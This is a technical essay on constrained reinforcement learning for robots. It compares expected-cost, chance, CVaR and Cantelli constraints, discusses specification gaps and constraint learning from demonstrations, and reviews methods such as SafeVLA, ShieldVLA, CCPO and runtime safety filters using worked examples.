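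Discounting can change which violations a limit allows. With a discount factor of 0.99, 25 unsafe steps at the start of an episode add about 22 to the discounted cost, while the same 25 steps starting at step 500 add only about 0.15. A discounted limit of 1 would forbid the early violations and allow the late ones, although the harm is the same.

Episode length matters just as much for limits on probability. Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid in 10-second episodes. At that length, a limit of one violation in ten episodes would permit a violation every 100 seconds on average. To keep the probability of any violation during an eight-hour shift below 1 per cent, the limit per episode would have to be about one in 288,000.

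### Two robots with the same average

The usual limit in Safety Gym is an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. A robot could meet it exactly by having 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or by having none in 39 episodes out of 40 and being unsafe for all 1,000 steps of the remaining one.

| Quantity | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 25 | 25 |
| Standard deviation of the total | 0 | 156 |
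| Probability of at least one unsafe step | 100% | 2.5% |
| Probability of a total above 100 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Average total in the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |
| Highest total | 25 | 1,000 |

Which robot is safer depends on the harm an unsafe step causes. If it means driving over a wet patch of floor, the steady robot is safer, because it is only a nuisance, while the erratic one is occasionally out of control for a whole episode. If every unsafe step is a collision with a person, the erratic robot is safer, because most of its episodes harm nobody. A limit on expected cost does not distinguish between the two. Kim and Oh (2022) make the same criticism of such limits in *TRC*, using two policies whose costs have equal means but different variances.

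A limit on the average cost still limits how often high-cost episodes can occur. Since costs can't be negative, the probability that an episode's total cost reaches x is at most the limit divided by x (Markov's inequality). With a limit of 25, at most a quarter of episodes can have a total of 100 or more, and at most one in 40 can be unsafe throughout. The erratic robot reaches this last bound exactly, so the average alone cannot provide a stronger guarantee.

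Testing may not reveal the difference either. If an engineer runs the erratic robot for 20 episodes, there is a 60 per cent chance that none will contain a violation and the measured average cost will be zero. Otherwise, the measured average will be at least 50, twice the true value of 25.

### From expected cost to the probability of harm

A limit on expected cost can also enforce a chance constraint, but it has to be far stricter than 25. The argument uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. For an episode of N steps,

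P(any unsafe step) ≤ P(step 1 is unsafe) + … + P(step N is unsafe).

The right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps. If the designer limits that number to 0.05, without discounting, at least 95 per cent of episodes will be free of violations. With a limit of 25, the bound gives no information, because no probability exceeds 1. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that chance constraints are hard to handle directly, so most researchers use an approximation such as this one or make extra assumptions.

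The converse fails because one episode can contain many unsafe steps. The erratic robot satisfies a chance limit of 2.5 per cent, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 25, which is 1,000 times the corresponding cost limit of 0.025. In a less extreme case, a robot strays into a forbidden area in one episode out of 100 and stays there for 10 steps. Its probability of a violation is 1 per cent, which is within a chance limit of 5 per cent, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, twice the cost limit of 0.05. Training with the cost limit would therefore exclude a policy that the designer would have accepted. The two constraints coincide if every episode ends at its first unsafe step, because the number of unsafe steps is then either zero or one.

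Limiting the share of time a robot spends in unsafe states is weaker than either. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces chance constraints with such averages because they suit standard training algorithms, and notes that meeting them is necessary but not sufficient for safety. The steady robot is in a safe state 97.5 per cent of the time but never completes an episode without a violation.

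### Limiting the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 5 per cent. Under a CVaR limit of 100, the steady robot passes with 25 and the erratic robot fails with 500. Under a 5 per cent limit on the probability of any unsafe step, the steady robot fails and the erratic robot passes. Neither limit is stricter in every case, so the designer has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing one.

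Kim and Oh train policies under a CVaR limit with a trust-region method similar to CPO. To keep the calculation practical, they assume that the total cost follows a bell curve, so the CVaR for the worst 5 per cent is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. For the erratic robot, this assumption gives 347 when the true value is 500. For the worst 2.5 per cent, it gives 390 when the true value is 1,000. The assumption can therefore badly underestimate the cost of rare disasters, which are the main reason to use CVaR. In their own navigation experiments, some of them with a real wheeled robot, Kim and Oh report that their method met its limits every time. Their cost distributions may have been closer to a bell curve, or the policies may have stayed far enough below the limits to absorb the error.

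### A bound from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid assuming any particular distribution. Their algorithm, Canary, limits the probability ε that an episode's total cost C exceeds a limit ℓ. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, as long as μ is below ℓ:

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

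Requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives the condition

μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ.

For ε = 0.02, the square root is 7, so the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If the limit is 150 and the mean is 100, the standard deviation can be at most about 7.

The Cantelli bound is very conservative, although no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter. Every policy that meets the Cantelli condition also meets the corresponding CVaR limit, and every policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint, but neither implication holds in reverse. With ε = 0.05, the erratic robot satisfies the chance constraint for any limit, because only 2.5 per cent of its episodes have any cost. It satisfies the CVaR constraint only if the limit is at least 500, and the Cantelli condition only if the limit is at least 706.

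To control the variance, the algorithm needs the average of C², which depends on how costs accumulate within an episode. Canary therefore adds the cost so far, y, to what the policy observes, and uses a second cost of c² + 2yc at each step. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, the first adds 1 to this second cost, the next adds 3, and the 25th adds 49. Unsafe steps therefore add more to the second cost when they are concentrated in a few episodes than when they are spread across many.

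The main advantage of using the mean and variance is a steadier training signal, because they are calculated from every episode that has a cost. If 2 per cent of episodes exceed the limit, an algorithm that counts only violations learns from about two episodes in a batch of 100, as does a CVaR method with ε = 0.02. The advantage largely disappears when most episodes have no cost, as with the erratic robot.

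Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with ε = 0.02 and 30 training runs each. The cost was energy use in the ant task, time in hazard areas in the navigation task, and visits to icy tiles in the frozen-lake task. The table gives the average probability of exceeding the limit, the share of runs that kept this probability within 2 per cent, and the return, measured over the second half of training. CPO used a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit.

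| Task | Canary | CPO with a CVaR limit | CPO counting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 3.0%, 0%, 203 |
| Navigation | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 |
| Frozen lake | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |

Canary was the most reliable method overall, but it gave up a lot of reward. On the navigation task, the CVaR method was equally reliable and obtained 60 per cent more reward.

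The proof behind the Cantelli condition doesn't explain all of this success. In every run on the ant and navigation tasks, the policy broke the condition. Its mean cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit with the ant and 5.0 in the navigation task, instead of the required 7. Most of these policies still met the 2 per cent limit, because Cantelli's inequality allows for the worst possible cost distribution and the actual distributions were milder. Their safety was therefore shown by experiment, not guaranteed by the proof. The same data are strong evidence against assuming that costs follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, violations would have been about two million times rarer than those observed with the ant and 30,000 times rarer in the navigation task.

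### Limits at every step

A limit that applies at every step can still be an average over episodes. The erratic robot is unsafe throughout one episode in 40, so its probability of being unsafe at each step is 2.5 per cent, and it satisfies a limit of 0.025 on the expected cost of every step.

The stronger version requires the cost to stay within the limit "almost surely", meaning with probability one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with such constraints when they must hold even during training. Wachi and colleagues mention planetary exploration and medical treatment as uses. They also describe a version in which the limit changes over time, as a speed limit does on a drive. This version can also cap the total cost of an episode, by setting the limit at each step to whatever remains of the episode's allowance.

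*Saute RL* builds on a similar idea by adding the remaining allowance to the state. In the idealised problem, exceeding the allowance incurs an infinite cost, so any policy with a finite expected cost is almost surely safe. The practical version has to use a large finite cost instead, and its solution usually, but not always, approximates the ideal one.

These guarantees are hard to apply to the networks in common use. A policy that samples its motor commands from a normal distribution gives every command some probability, including dangerous ones. Kim and colleagues say that a limit of zero is hard to satisfy with random policies, so they allowed undesirable events such as body contact in 2.5 per cent of steps. A method such as ATACOM, which changes each command before the robot executes it, can enforce a limit at every step, but only with a correct model of the robot and its surroundings.

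### Hazards without a cost

All of these forms restrict only the costs that the designer has defined. On the first constrained level of Safety Gym's goal task, the robot has to avoid hazard areas, but hitting the fragile vase in the scene adds no cost. The push task has a similar level where hitting a pillar adds no cost. Ray and colleagues made these choices deliberately, and the harder levels do assign a cost to hitting vases and pillars. On the easier goal level, a policy could hit the vase in every episode and still have a total cost of zero, the best possible safety score.

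Adding a constraint can increase a harm that the specification leaves out. Suppose the parcel robot has a third route, through a display of vases, with a reward of 9 and no listed cost. Without constraints, the robot always takes the fast route for a reward of 10 and breaks no vases. A limit of 0.05 on expected collisions reduces the collisions that the designer counted, but the best feasible policy then takes the fast route on only a quarter of trips and breaks vases on the rest, for an average return of 9.25.

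A learned cost function can have similar gaps. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample with one safe action and one unsafe action. The unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a real cost of 1, and the cost limit is zero. The algorithm trains the policy in a learned model whose data never included the unsafe event, so the model predicts a cost of zero for both actions. A multiplier that responds to real costs rises after every update. But the policy update multiplies the predicted cost by this multiplier, and the result is always zero, so the policy stays unsafe however high the multiplier goes. In this case, the engineer can at least see from the rising multiplier that something is wrong. If the designer never defined a cost for the event, the measured cost is also zero, so the multiplier doesn't rise and the engineer gets no warning.

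One could try to avoid listing hazards by requiring the robot never to do anything it can't undo. Ray and colleagues call this a good rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a general definition of safety, because some irreversible actions are good. The rule would protect the vase, but it would also stop the robot from drilling a hole or cooking a meal.

### Costs that measure the wrong thing

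A designer can also list the right hazard but measure it badly. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, every unsafe step counted as 1, whatever its cause. Twenty-five steps at the edge of a hazard area therefore counted the same as 25 steps in contact with a moving obstacle, and hitting two things at once counted no more than hitting one.

A robot can satisfy a constraint on an average over body parts even when one part performs badly. Kim and colleagues' study, for example, requires Raibo's feet to clear the ground by an average of at least 7 centimetres at the top of each step. A robot that lifted three feet by 10 centimetres and dragged the fourth would average 7.5 centimetres and pass. The gait constraint would probably allow this as well, because one foot out of step half the time produces a cost of 0.125, and the limit is 0.25. The constraints on foot slip and on differences between left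 and right make such a walk unlikely. A set of constraints may therefore work well together even if some are weak individually, but removing or relaxing one can expose a gap in another.

### Limits that no policy can meet

Mestres and colleagues required their humanoid to keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground while walking and at most 0.2 metres above it while crawling. No policy can satisfy both limits at once, and they trained a separate policy for each movement. Conflicts between 11 constraints on a new robot may be much harder to see in advance.

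The algorithms don't report that a specification is impossible. A Lagrange multiplier keeps rising, so the reward gradually stops influencing the policy, and CPO stays in its recovery step. An engineer can mistake either of these for training that needs more time.

The form of the constraint also affects whether a solution exists. Tangri and Calliess point out that some limits can be met as chance constraints but not under the stricter Cantelli condition. SPiDR adds a penalty for uncertainty to its costs, which can also leave no feasible policy. As and colleagues assume that a feasible policy exists and say that the alternatives are to improve the simulator or to learn safely on the real robot.

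### New conditions and new tasks

Meeting a limit in training guarantees little about other conditions unless the designer can say how different they are. As and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. The expected cost on the real robot is at most the expected cost in simulation plus the average of

γL/(1 − γ) · W,

where W is the distance between the simulator's predictions for the next state and what really happens, and L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance. Suppose γ = 0.99, the simulator is wrong by 1 centimetre per step, and L is 10 per metre. The extra term is then 99 × 10 × 0.01 = 9.9. A policy that just meets a limit of 10 in simulation is guaranteed only to stay below 19.9 in reality. For a floor or obstacle that nobody considered, neither W nor L is known.

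Robots often cope with new conditions even though the constraints don't guarantee it. Raibo's simulated terrain consisted of hills, steps and stairs, but the engineers found by testing the real robot that it could also walk over leaves and unstable planks.

A new task usually requires new training. Kim and colleagues' walking policy used a trot, in which diagonal pairs of legs step together. To obtain a bounding gait, they changed the timing in the gait constraint, and to make the robot crawl under an obstacle, they changed the permitted body height and hip angles. They left the other settings alone and described the changes as straightforward, which supports their case that constraints are convenient for engineers. But each change required training a new policy. The original policy had no input for changing the permitted height.

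### Do constraints only move the alignment problem?

These failures support a general objection that Ray and colleagues discuss in their 2019 paper. Critics say that constraints move the alignment problem, that of making an agent behave as its users intend, from one formula to another instead of solving it. In reinforcement learning, this problem appears mainly as rewards that look correct but lead to behaviour nobody wanted. A constrained agent still needs a reward, and it needs costs and limits as well.

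Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with learning from people. Researchers already learn rewards from demonstrations and human judgements, and the same techniques can produce cost functions. They also conjecture that separating things to do from things to avoid makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks.

The objection is right that a person or a dataset still has to supply the content of the constraints. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) compares the difficulty of writing constraints by hand to that of designing rewards. Its example is an off-road vehicle that has to avoid terrain on which it would flip over. This requirement is easy to state in words but hard to turn into a function of slope, soil and speed. Learning the cost from data helps, but it replaces the designer's omissions with gaps in the data,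 as the 2026 counterexample shows.

The reply's point about transfer is stronger, as the two-route problem shows. Suppose a penalty weight of 30 keeps the robot on the slow route, and a new customer pays twice as much for every delivery. The fast route now scores 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 14 and the slow one 12, so the robot always takes the fast route, with four times the permitted collisions. A collision limit of 0.05 can stay the same, because training finds the new weight by itself. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues ask whether building constraints into a corrected reward could replace learning them separately. Such a correction would have to still work when the task's rewards change in this way.

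Experiments give the conjecture some support. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), constraints learned from examples of driving transferred to new tasks and environments, where methods that learned a reward instead often did poorly. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), a robot that had learned a constraint for carrying a tray also carried it safely around a T-shaped object that was not in the demonstrations. However, a transferred constraint can keep a robot safe by preventing it from doing its job. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) transferred constraints from a simulated ant to a simpler robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Two comparison methods achieved zero cost but earned less reward than an agent trained without constraints.

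The more recent work suggests that whether a constraint transfers to another task or robot depends on what it describes. The humanoid's minimum height of 0.67 metres protects it from falling when it walks but makes crawling impossible, so this limit is specific to walking. Kim and colleagues' robots mostly shared the same limits, but the small Mini-cheetah needed a foot clearance of 5 centimetres because 7 was too much. The 2025 paper on learned constraints finds that a constraint learned from demonstrations describes a backward reachable tube, meaning all the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. Those states depend on the machine. A heavy vehicle may need 4 metres to stop before a wall and a light one only 1 metre. A constraint learned from the heavy vehicle would therefore keep the light one needlessly far away, while one learned from the light vehicle would let the heavy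 one crash.

Ray and colleagues' example, "Do not strike a person", is a favourable case because it describes a harm rather than a way of moving. Even so, someone must still decide how early each new robot has to brake, and must define harmful contact differently for a robot that helps patients out of bed than for one that carries parcels. Separating costs from rewards makes these decisions easier to find and change than they would be in a single reward formula.

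## Can the specification be learned from people or changed after training?

Researchers have tried to loosen the fixed specification in four ways: inferring constraints from demonstrations, learning costs from human judgements, training a policy that takes its limit as an input, and using a safety filter to correct a trained policy's actions while the robot runs. The first two leave the designer less to write, but the robot still has to train again whenever the constraints change. A policy that takes its limit as an input can follow a new limit immediately, but not a new kind of constraint. A safety filter can enforce a new kind of constraint without retraining, as long as the robot can measure the quantities involved and has a good model of its own motion.

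### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Some rules are easier to follow than to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the safe gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such a rule from the behaviour of people who follow it. The algorithm is given the reward, so it can work out what an unconstrained agent would do. It infers a constraint where a demonstrator passes up reward that such an agent would collect.

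Suppose the parcel robot again has a fast route with a reward of 10, a route through the vases with a reward of 9 and a slow route with a reward of 6. A person steers it along the slow route every time. The method in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* assumes that demonstrators never choose a forbidden route, and that they choose each permitted one with a probability proportional to e^(β × reward). The number β describes how reliably they pick the best option. With β = 1, the probability of a slow trip depends on which routes are forbidden:

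| Forbidden routes | Probability of the slow route |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| Fast | 4.7% |
| Fast and vases | 100% |

Forbidding both routes explains the demonstrations best, so the robot learns to avoid the vases. The main attraction of the approach is that no designer had to list them.

A real robot has too many possible paths to list, so a neural network estimates whether each action is permitted in each state. Training alternates between using a multiplier method to train a policy under the current constraints and lowering the network's estimates for actions that this policy takes but the demonstrators don't. The process stops when the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

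The paper's experiments used simulated half-cheetah and ant robots, which can both run backwards more easily than forwards. The demonstrators never went more than 3 units behind the starting point. In ten training runs per robot, the method matched the demonstrators' performance without being given this boundary. In a simpler task, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile of a race track. Without constraints, it drove back and forth onto the same tile. Demonstrations of complete laps taught it to go round the track as intended.

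### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

If we add a fourth route, through a loading bay, with a reward of 2, a sensible demonstrator will hardly ever take it, whether or not it is forbidden, because the slow route has a higher reward. Once the fast route and the vases are off limits, forbidding the loading bay as well raises the probability of a slow trip only from 98 to 100 per cent. The training objective includes a small penalty for each forbidden action, so the algorithm may well leave the bay permitted. The robot would then drive into a bay full of forklifts if a later customer paid well for deliveries there.

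*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward is known and looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, which *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as the usual practice. Choosing the smallest set selects one of the many that fit the data, but that set isn't necessarily the safest.

The problem is even harder when the reward is unknown, because a person who always takes the slow route may simply dislike the fast one. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that demonstrations reveal less about the reward once a constraint is active. In the original two-route problem, for example, a limit of 0.05 on expected collisions makes a perfect demonstrator take the fast route a quarter of the time, whether its reward is 7 or 700.

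Most of these algorithms also have to try out behaviour that the demonstrators avoided, which is dangerous outside a simulator. Some work from recorded data instead, but the recordings include behaviour from policies that may have broken the constraints. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. The method first uses them to learn a model of how the robot moves. It then uses the model to search for small changes to a demonstrated path that would have earned more reward. The method assumes that a good demonstrator would have taken these changed paths if they were allowed, so it treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour.

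The method also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. They imply that if a small change to a demonstrated path would increase the reward, some constraint must rule out that change. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from recorded data, and it produced safer policies.

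This removes the need for unsafe data, but it relies heavily on the demonstrators being nearly optimal. If a cautious driver always leaves 3 metres where 1 metre would be safe, the method cannot distinguish the driver's habit from a safety requirement. The learned model is also reliable only near the demonstrated paths. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses excessive caution by scoring each action for both reward and safety. Its algorithm accepts some potentially unsafe steps if they lead to much higher rewards, which a designer may not want.

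A learned constraint can transfer to a new setting more easily than the policy can. *ILCL* (2025) presents a method for learning constraints on the order of events, such as opening a valve before starting a pump. The transfer tests used 18 new environments, and each required a newly trained policy.

### Learning costs from human judgements

People can often recognise harm even when they can't demonstrate the task. Dai and colleagues used this ability in Safe RLHF, a method they introduced for language models in 2023. People compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. One network learned a reward from the helpfulness judgements, and another learned a cost from the harm judgements. A multiplier method then increased the reward while keeping the average cost within a limit. This removed the need to write a formula for harm, but someone still had to choose the examples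 and tell the judges what counted as harmful.

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained training to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's actions. They name Safe RLHF as an inspiration and took their training method from it, but SafeVLA's costs come from hand-written tests that the simulator evaluates automatically, not from human judgements.

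The tests cover five hazards: getting stuck in corners, hitting objects that have gone out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. For example, a collision is a corner violation if too little of the floor within a certain radius is accessible. Each violation counts as 1, whether the robot bumps into a wall or touches a stove.

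Zhang and colleagues trained the model in simulated homes and compared it with FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the same kind of model only for task success. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per episode.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Cost, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 12.4 | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 7.1 | 92.8% | 0.4 |
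| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 43.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks combined, the cost fell by 84 per cent without any loss of success. This is a large improvement, but the limit was 20 per cent of the cost that FLaRe had reached. Such a limit specifies how much safer the robot should be than an unsafe one, not how much harm is acceptable. The fetching robot still had about eight violations per episode.

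Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the robot had learned to avoid hazards outside its specification. They asked GPT-4, a language model, to suggest new categories of unsafe behaviour from recordings, and it gave five, including repeated collisions with doors and knocking objects over. SafeVLA had an average cost of 0.5 on these, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. However, the original five tests already caught between 95 and 100 per cent of the incidents in each new category, so the result is weak evidence about hazards that the designers had missed. A two-armed robot also ran a SafeVLA policy for picking up objects, but the only evidence is videos, without a count of violations.

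### Scoring images against written questions

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, come closer to learning costs from judgements, although a machine makes most of them. A ready-made vision-language model scores every camera image from 0 to 1 on each of a set of written questions. For the navigation robots, Tayal and Nambi use five questions and set the weights by hand. The scores in this table are invented to show the calculation.

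| Question | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Is the robot heading towards an obstacle? | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Is it touching one? | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| How well hidden is the obstacle? | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| How little room is there to manoeuvre? | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The total is 7.6 out of a possible 19. To decide whether 7.6 is dangerous, the method uses one label per episode, which records only whether anything unsafe happened. It then statistically fits the threshold that best separates images from safe and unsafe episodes. If that threshold is 10, this image counts as safe by a margin of 2.4.

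Another network then learns to predict the smallest margin the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from that point on. Where this prediction is well above zero, the policy is trained only to increase reward. Elsewhere, it is trained only to increase the margin. A multiplier method, by contrast, weighs cost against reward in every state. Averaged over five navigation and manipulation environments, ShieldVLA incurred 57 per cent less cost than SafeVLA and had a success rate 13 percentage points higher.

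ShieldVLA greatly reduces the human work, but someone still has to choose the questions and weights, and the vision-language model has to detect the danger. The labels are crude because every image from an unsafe episode counts as unsafe, even those from long before the accident. If the scores rank a safe image as more dangerous than an unsafe one, a larger model suggests a new question that would distinguish them. This can uncover a forgotten hazard, but only if the episode labels treat it as harmful. All of this happens before or during training. The finished policy no longer uses the questions, so changing one means training again.

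*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model that predicts what the robot's camera will see after each action, and estimates the risk of collision from the model's internal representation of the scene. This lets the robot practise without real accidents. The video model probably shares the weakness of other learned models, which can predict a cost of zero for a harm that never appeared in their data.

### Giving the policy its limit as an input

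A designer who is unsure about a limit, or expects it to change, can avoid training a separate policy for every value. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a single policy that receives the limit together with its observations. In the two-route problem, the best probability of taking the fast route is 5d for any limit d up to 0.2. A policy that has learned this relationship takes the fast route a quarter of the time at d = 0.05 and half the time at d = 0.1, and the operator can switch between these limits at any moment.

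On a real task the relationship is not a straight line, and the algorithm has data for only a few limits. Yao and colleagues' algorithm, CCPO, estimates future reward and cost for the other limits by splitting each estimate into two parts:

Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d).

The list of numbers ψ describes the state and action, and the list z describes the effect of the limit. Neural networks produce both lists, and the dot means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The algorithm learns ψ from all its data, so it only has to work out how z changes with the limit. It then calculates the ideal action probabilities for many limits, using almost the same formula as FOCOPS, and trains the policy to match them.

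Yao and colleagues collected data at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the policies at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. They compared CCPO with a multiplier method that received the limit as an additional input, and with blends of TRPO-Lagrangian policies. They trained one of these policies for each of the three original limits and blended the two whose limits were nearest to the tested limit. The table gives the average amount by which the cost exceeded the limit, counting zero when the policy stayed within it.

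| Simulated task | CCPO | Limit as a plain input | Blended policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Car, circle | 1.6 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Drone, circle | 0.3 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Drone, run | 0.2 | 8.7 | 48.0 |
| Ant, run | 3.1 | 8.5 | 0.2 |

CCPO followed the limits far more closely than the plain input did. Blending did better than CCPO only for the ant, where it earned about 5 per cent less reward. On the other four tasks, doubling the number of separate policies from three to six reduced the blends' average excess from 16.7 to 12.5, still far above CCPO's 0.7. All of these results come from simulation.

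Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the excess at limits without data. The bound shrinks as the number of limits with data grows. The proof assumes that the split into ψ and z is exact and that z is close to a polynomial in d. Neither assumption is easy to check for a particular robot.

State augmentation, the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, should allow the same kind of change, because the limit appears only in the rule that updates the multiplier while the robot works. So an operator could enter a new limit without retraining the network, though the robot would meet it only on average over the long run.

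### A new number or a new kind of constraint

Changing a limit is much easier than changing what it applies to. In the running tasks above, the robot incurs a cost for crossing a boundary and for going too fast. The operator can lower the limit on the total cost from 40 to 20, but can't lower the top speed or make boundaries matter more than speed, because both costs are added into the same total. Separate inputs for the two costs would solve this problem, but the designer would have to plan for them before training. Even then, the operator couldn't use them to stop the robot from breaking a vase, because neither cost covers that.

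Whether a robot obeys an instruction such as "stay out of the kitchen" depends on what instructions affected in training. Language still seems a more flexible input, since a robot that understands instructions could presumably understand this one. In SafeVLA, the instruction affects the reward by telling the robot which object to find, but the costs come from the same five hazards whatever the instruction says. A request to avoid the kitchen would therefore not have changed any cost during training.

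Zhang and colleagues' tests with altered instructions fit this explanation. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the success rate on the search task from 86.5 to 74.9 per cent, and garbled text lowered it to 29.6 per cent. In both cases, the average cost rose only from 1.9 to about 2.5. Reassuringly, misunderstanding an instruction doesn't make the robot behave recklessly. But if the robot's caution hardly depends on the wording, an operator probably can't use instructions to make it more careful.

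For a robot to follow constraints stated in words, the designer would have to train it on many of them, each paired with a cost function. The robot might then handle new combinations of familiar ideas, such as an instruction to stay out of a room it knows only as a destination. This would widen the range of constraints that can change after training, but someone would still have to define the cost in borderline cases, such as when a robot told to "stay out" has one wheel over the threshold.

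### Adding a filter after training

A runtime safety filter corrects a policy's commands just before the motors carry them out, without changing the policy itself. Unlike the filters that some robots use while learning, you can add it to any finished policy. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such filter, Acc-CBF-QP, and reports tests on a robot arm and a humanoid.

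At every control cycle, the filter looks for the joint accelerations a that solve

minimise |Ma + D − τ|², subject to all limits.

Here τ is the list of motor torques that the policy's command would produce. M describes the robot's inertia, and D is the torque that gravity, motion and outside forces require, so Ma + D is the torque needed for the accelerations a. The filter picks the permitted accelerations whose torques are closest to τ. If the command already respects every limit, the filter passes it on unchanged.

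Each limit has to become a bound on acceleration. For a joint that must not turn past a certain angle, the bound in its simplest form is

acceleration ≤ −kv + (k²/4) · (remaining angle),

where v is the joint's speed towards the limit and the designer chooses k. Suppose k = 10 and the joint is moving at 1 radian per second. With 0.6 radians left, it may accelerate at up to 5 radians per second squared. With 0.1 left, the bound is −7.5, so the joint has to brake at that rate or harder, whatever the policy asks for. Similar formulas cover joint speed and the distance between parts of the body.

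Because the objective is quadratic and the bounds are linear, this is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly. On the humanoid, a full cycle took about 0.35 of the 2.5 milliseconds available.

### Tests on an arm and a humanoid

The arm, a seven-joint Kinova Gen3, ran a publicly available policy trained without safety constraints. In normal use, the filter made no measurable difference to the arm's movements. When Muraccioli and colleagues started the arm in a posture the policy had not trained with, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. With the filter, the arm stayed within its limits.

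The humanoid, a Unitree H1 with 19 joints, had a walking policy trained with Constraints as Terminations. Training had limited joint angles, torques and collisions between the ankles. The filter enforced those limits and also limited joint speeds and collisions between other parts of the body, which training had not. The table shows violations per second on the real robot for the policy alone and for two versions of the filter. One version stays as close as possible to the policy's torques, as in the formula above, and the other to its accelerations.

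| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torques | Filter, accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Nearly all of the paper's headline 92 per cent drop, from 10.04 to 0.80, comes from torque, which the robot's controller chooses directly. Capping each torque at its maximum should achieve much the same without a model of the robot. Speed is the better test, because the filter has to predict how the robot will move. In runs of about a minute, one version reduced speed violations by about a quarter and the other increased them by about a quarter. I would not read much into either change. The robot never broke the self-collision limit even without the filter, so the hardware test provides little evidence that a filter can add a new kind of constraint to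 a walking robot.

In simulation, both versions eliminated every violation, so the violations on the real robot probably come from differences between it and the model. The H1's actual mass differed from the manufacturer's description by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of its weight. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected the model as well as they could and added an estimator for outside forces, but the estimator responds late when a foot hits the ground. They also prove a bound on how far a joint can exceed its speed limit for a given error in predicted acceleration. With an error of at most 5 radians per second squared and k = 10, a joint that starts within its limit may exceed it by up to 5/10 = 0.5 radians per second.

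The filter doesn't prevent falls, because staying upright is not one of its constraints. In 200 simulated trials with a demanding speed command, it raised the median trial length from 2.6 to 3.1 seconds. Every filtered trial ended in a fall, whereas most unfiltered trials ended because a joint exceeded its limit. On rough ground, the limits sometimes conflicted and the optimisation had no solution. The filter then either damped the joints or returned control to the policy with capped torques, and the guarantee no longer held in either case.

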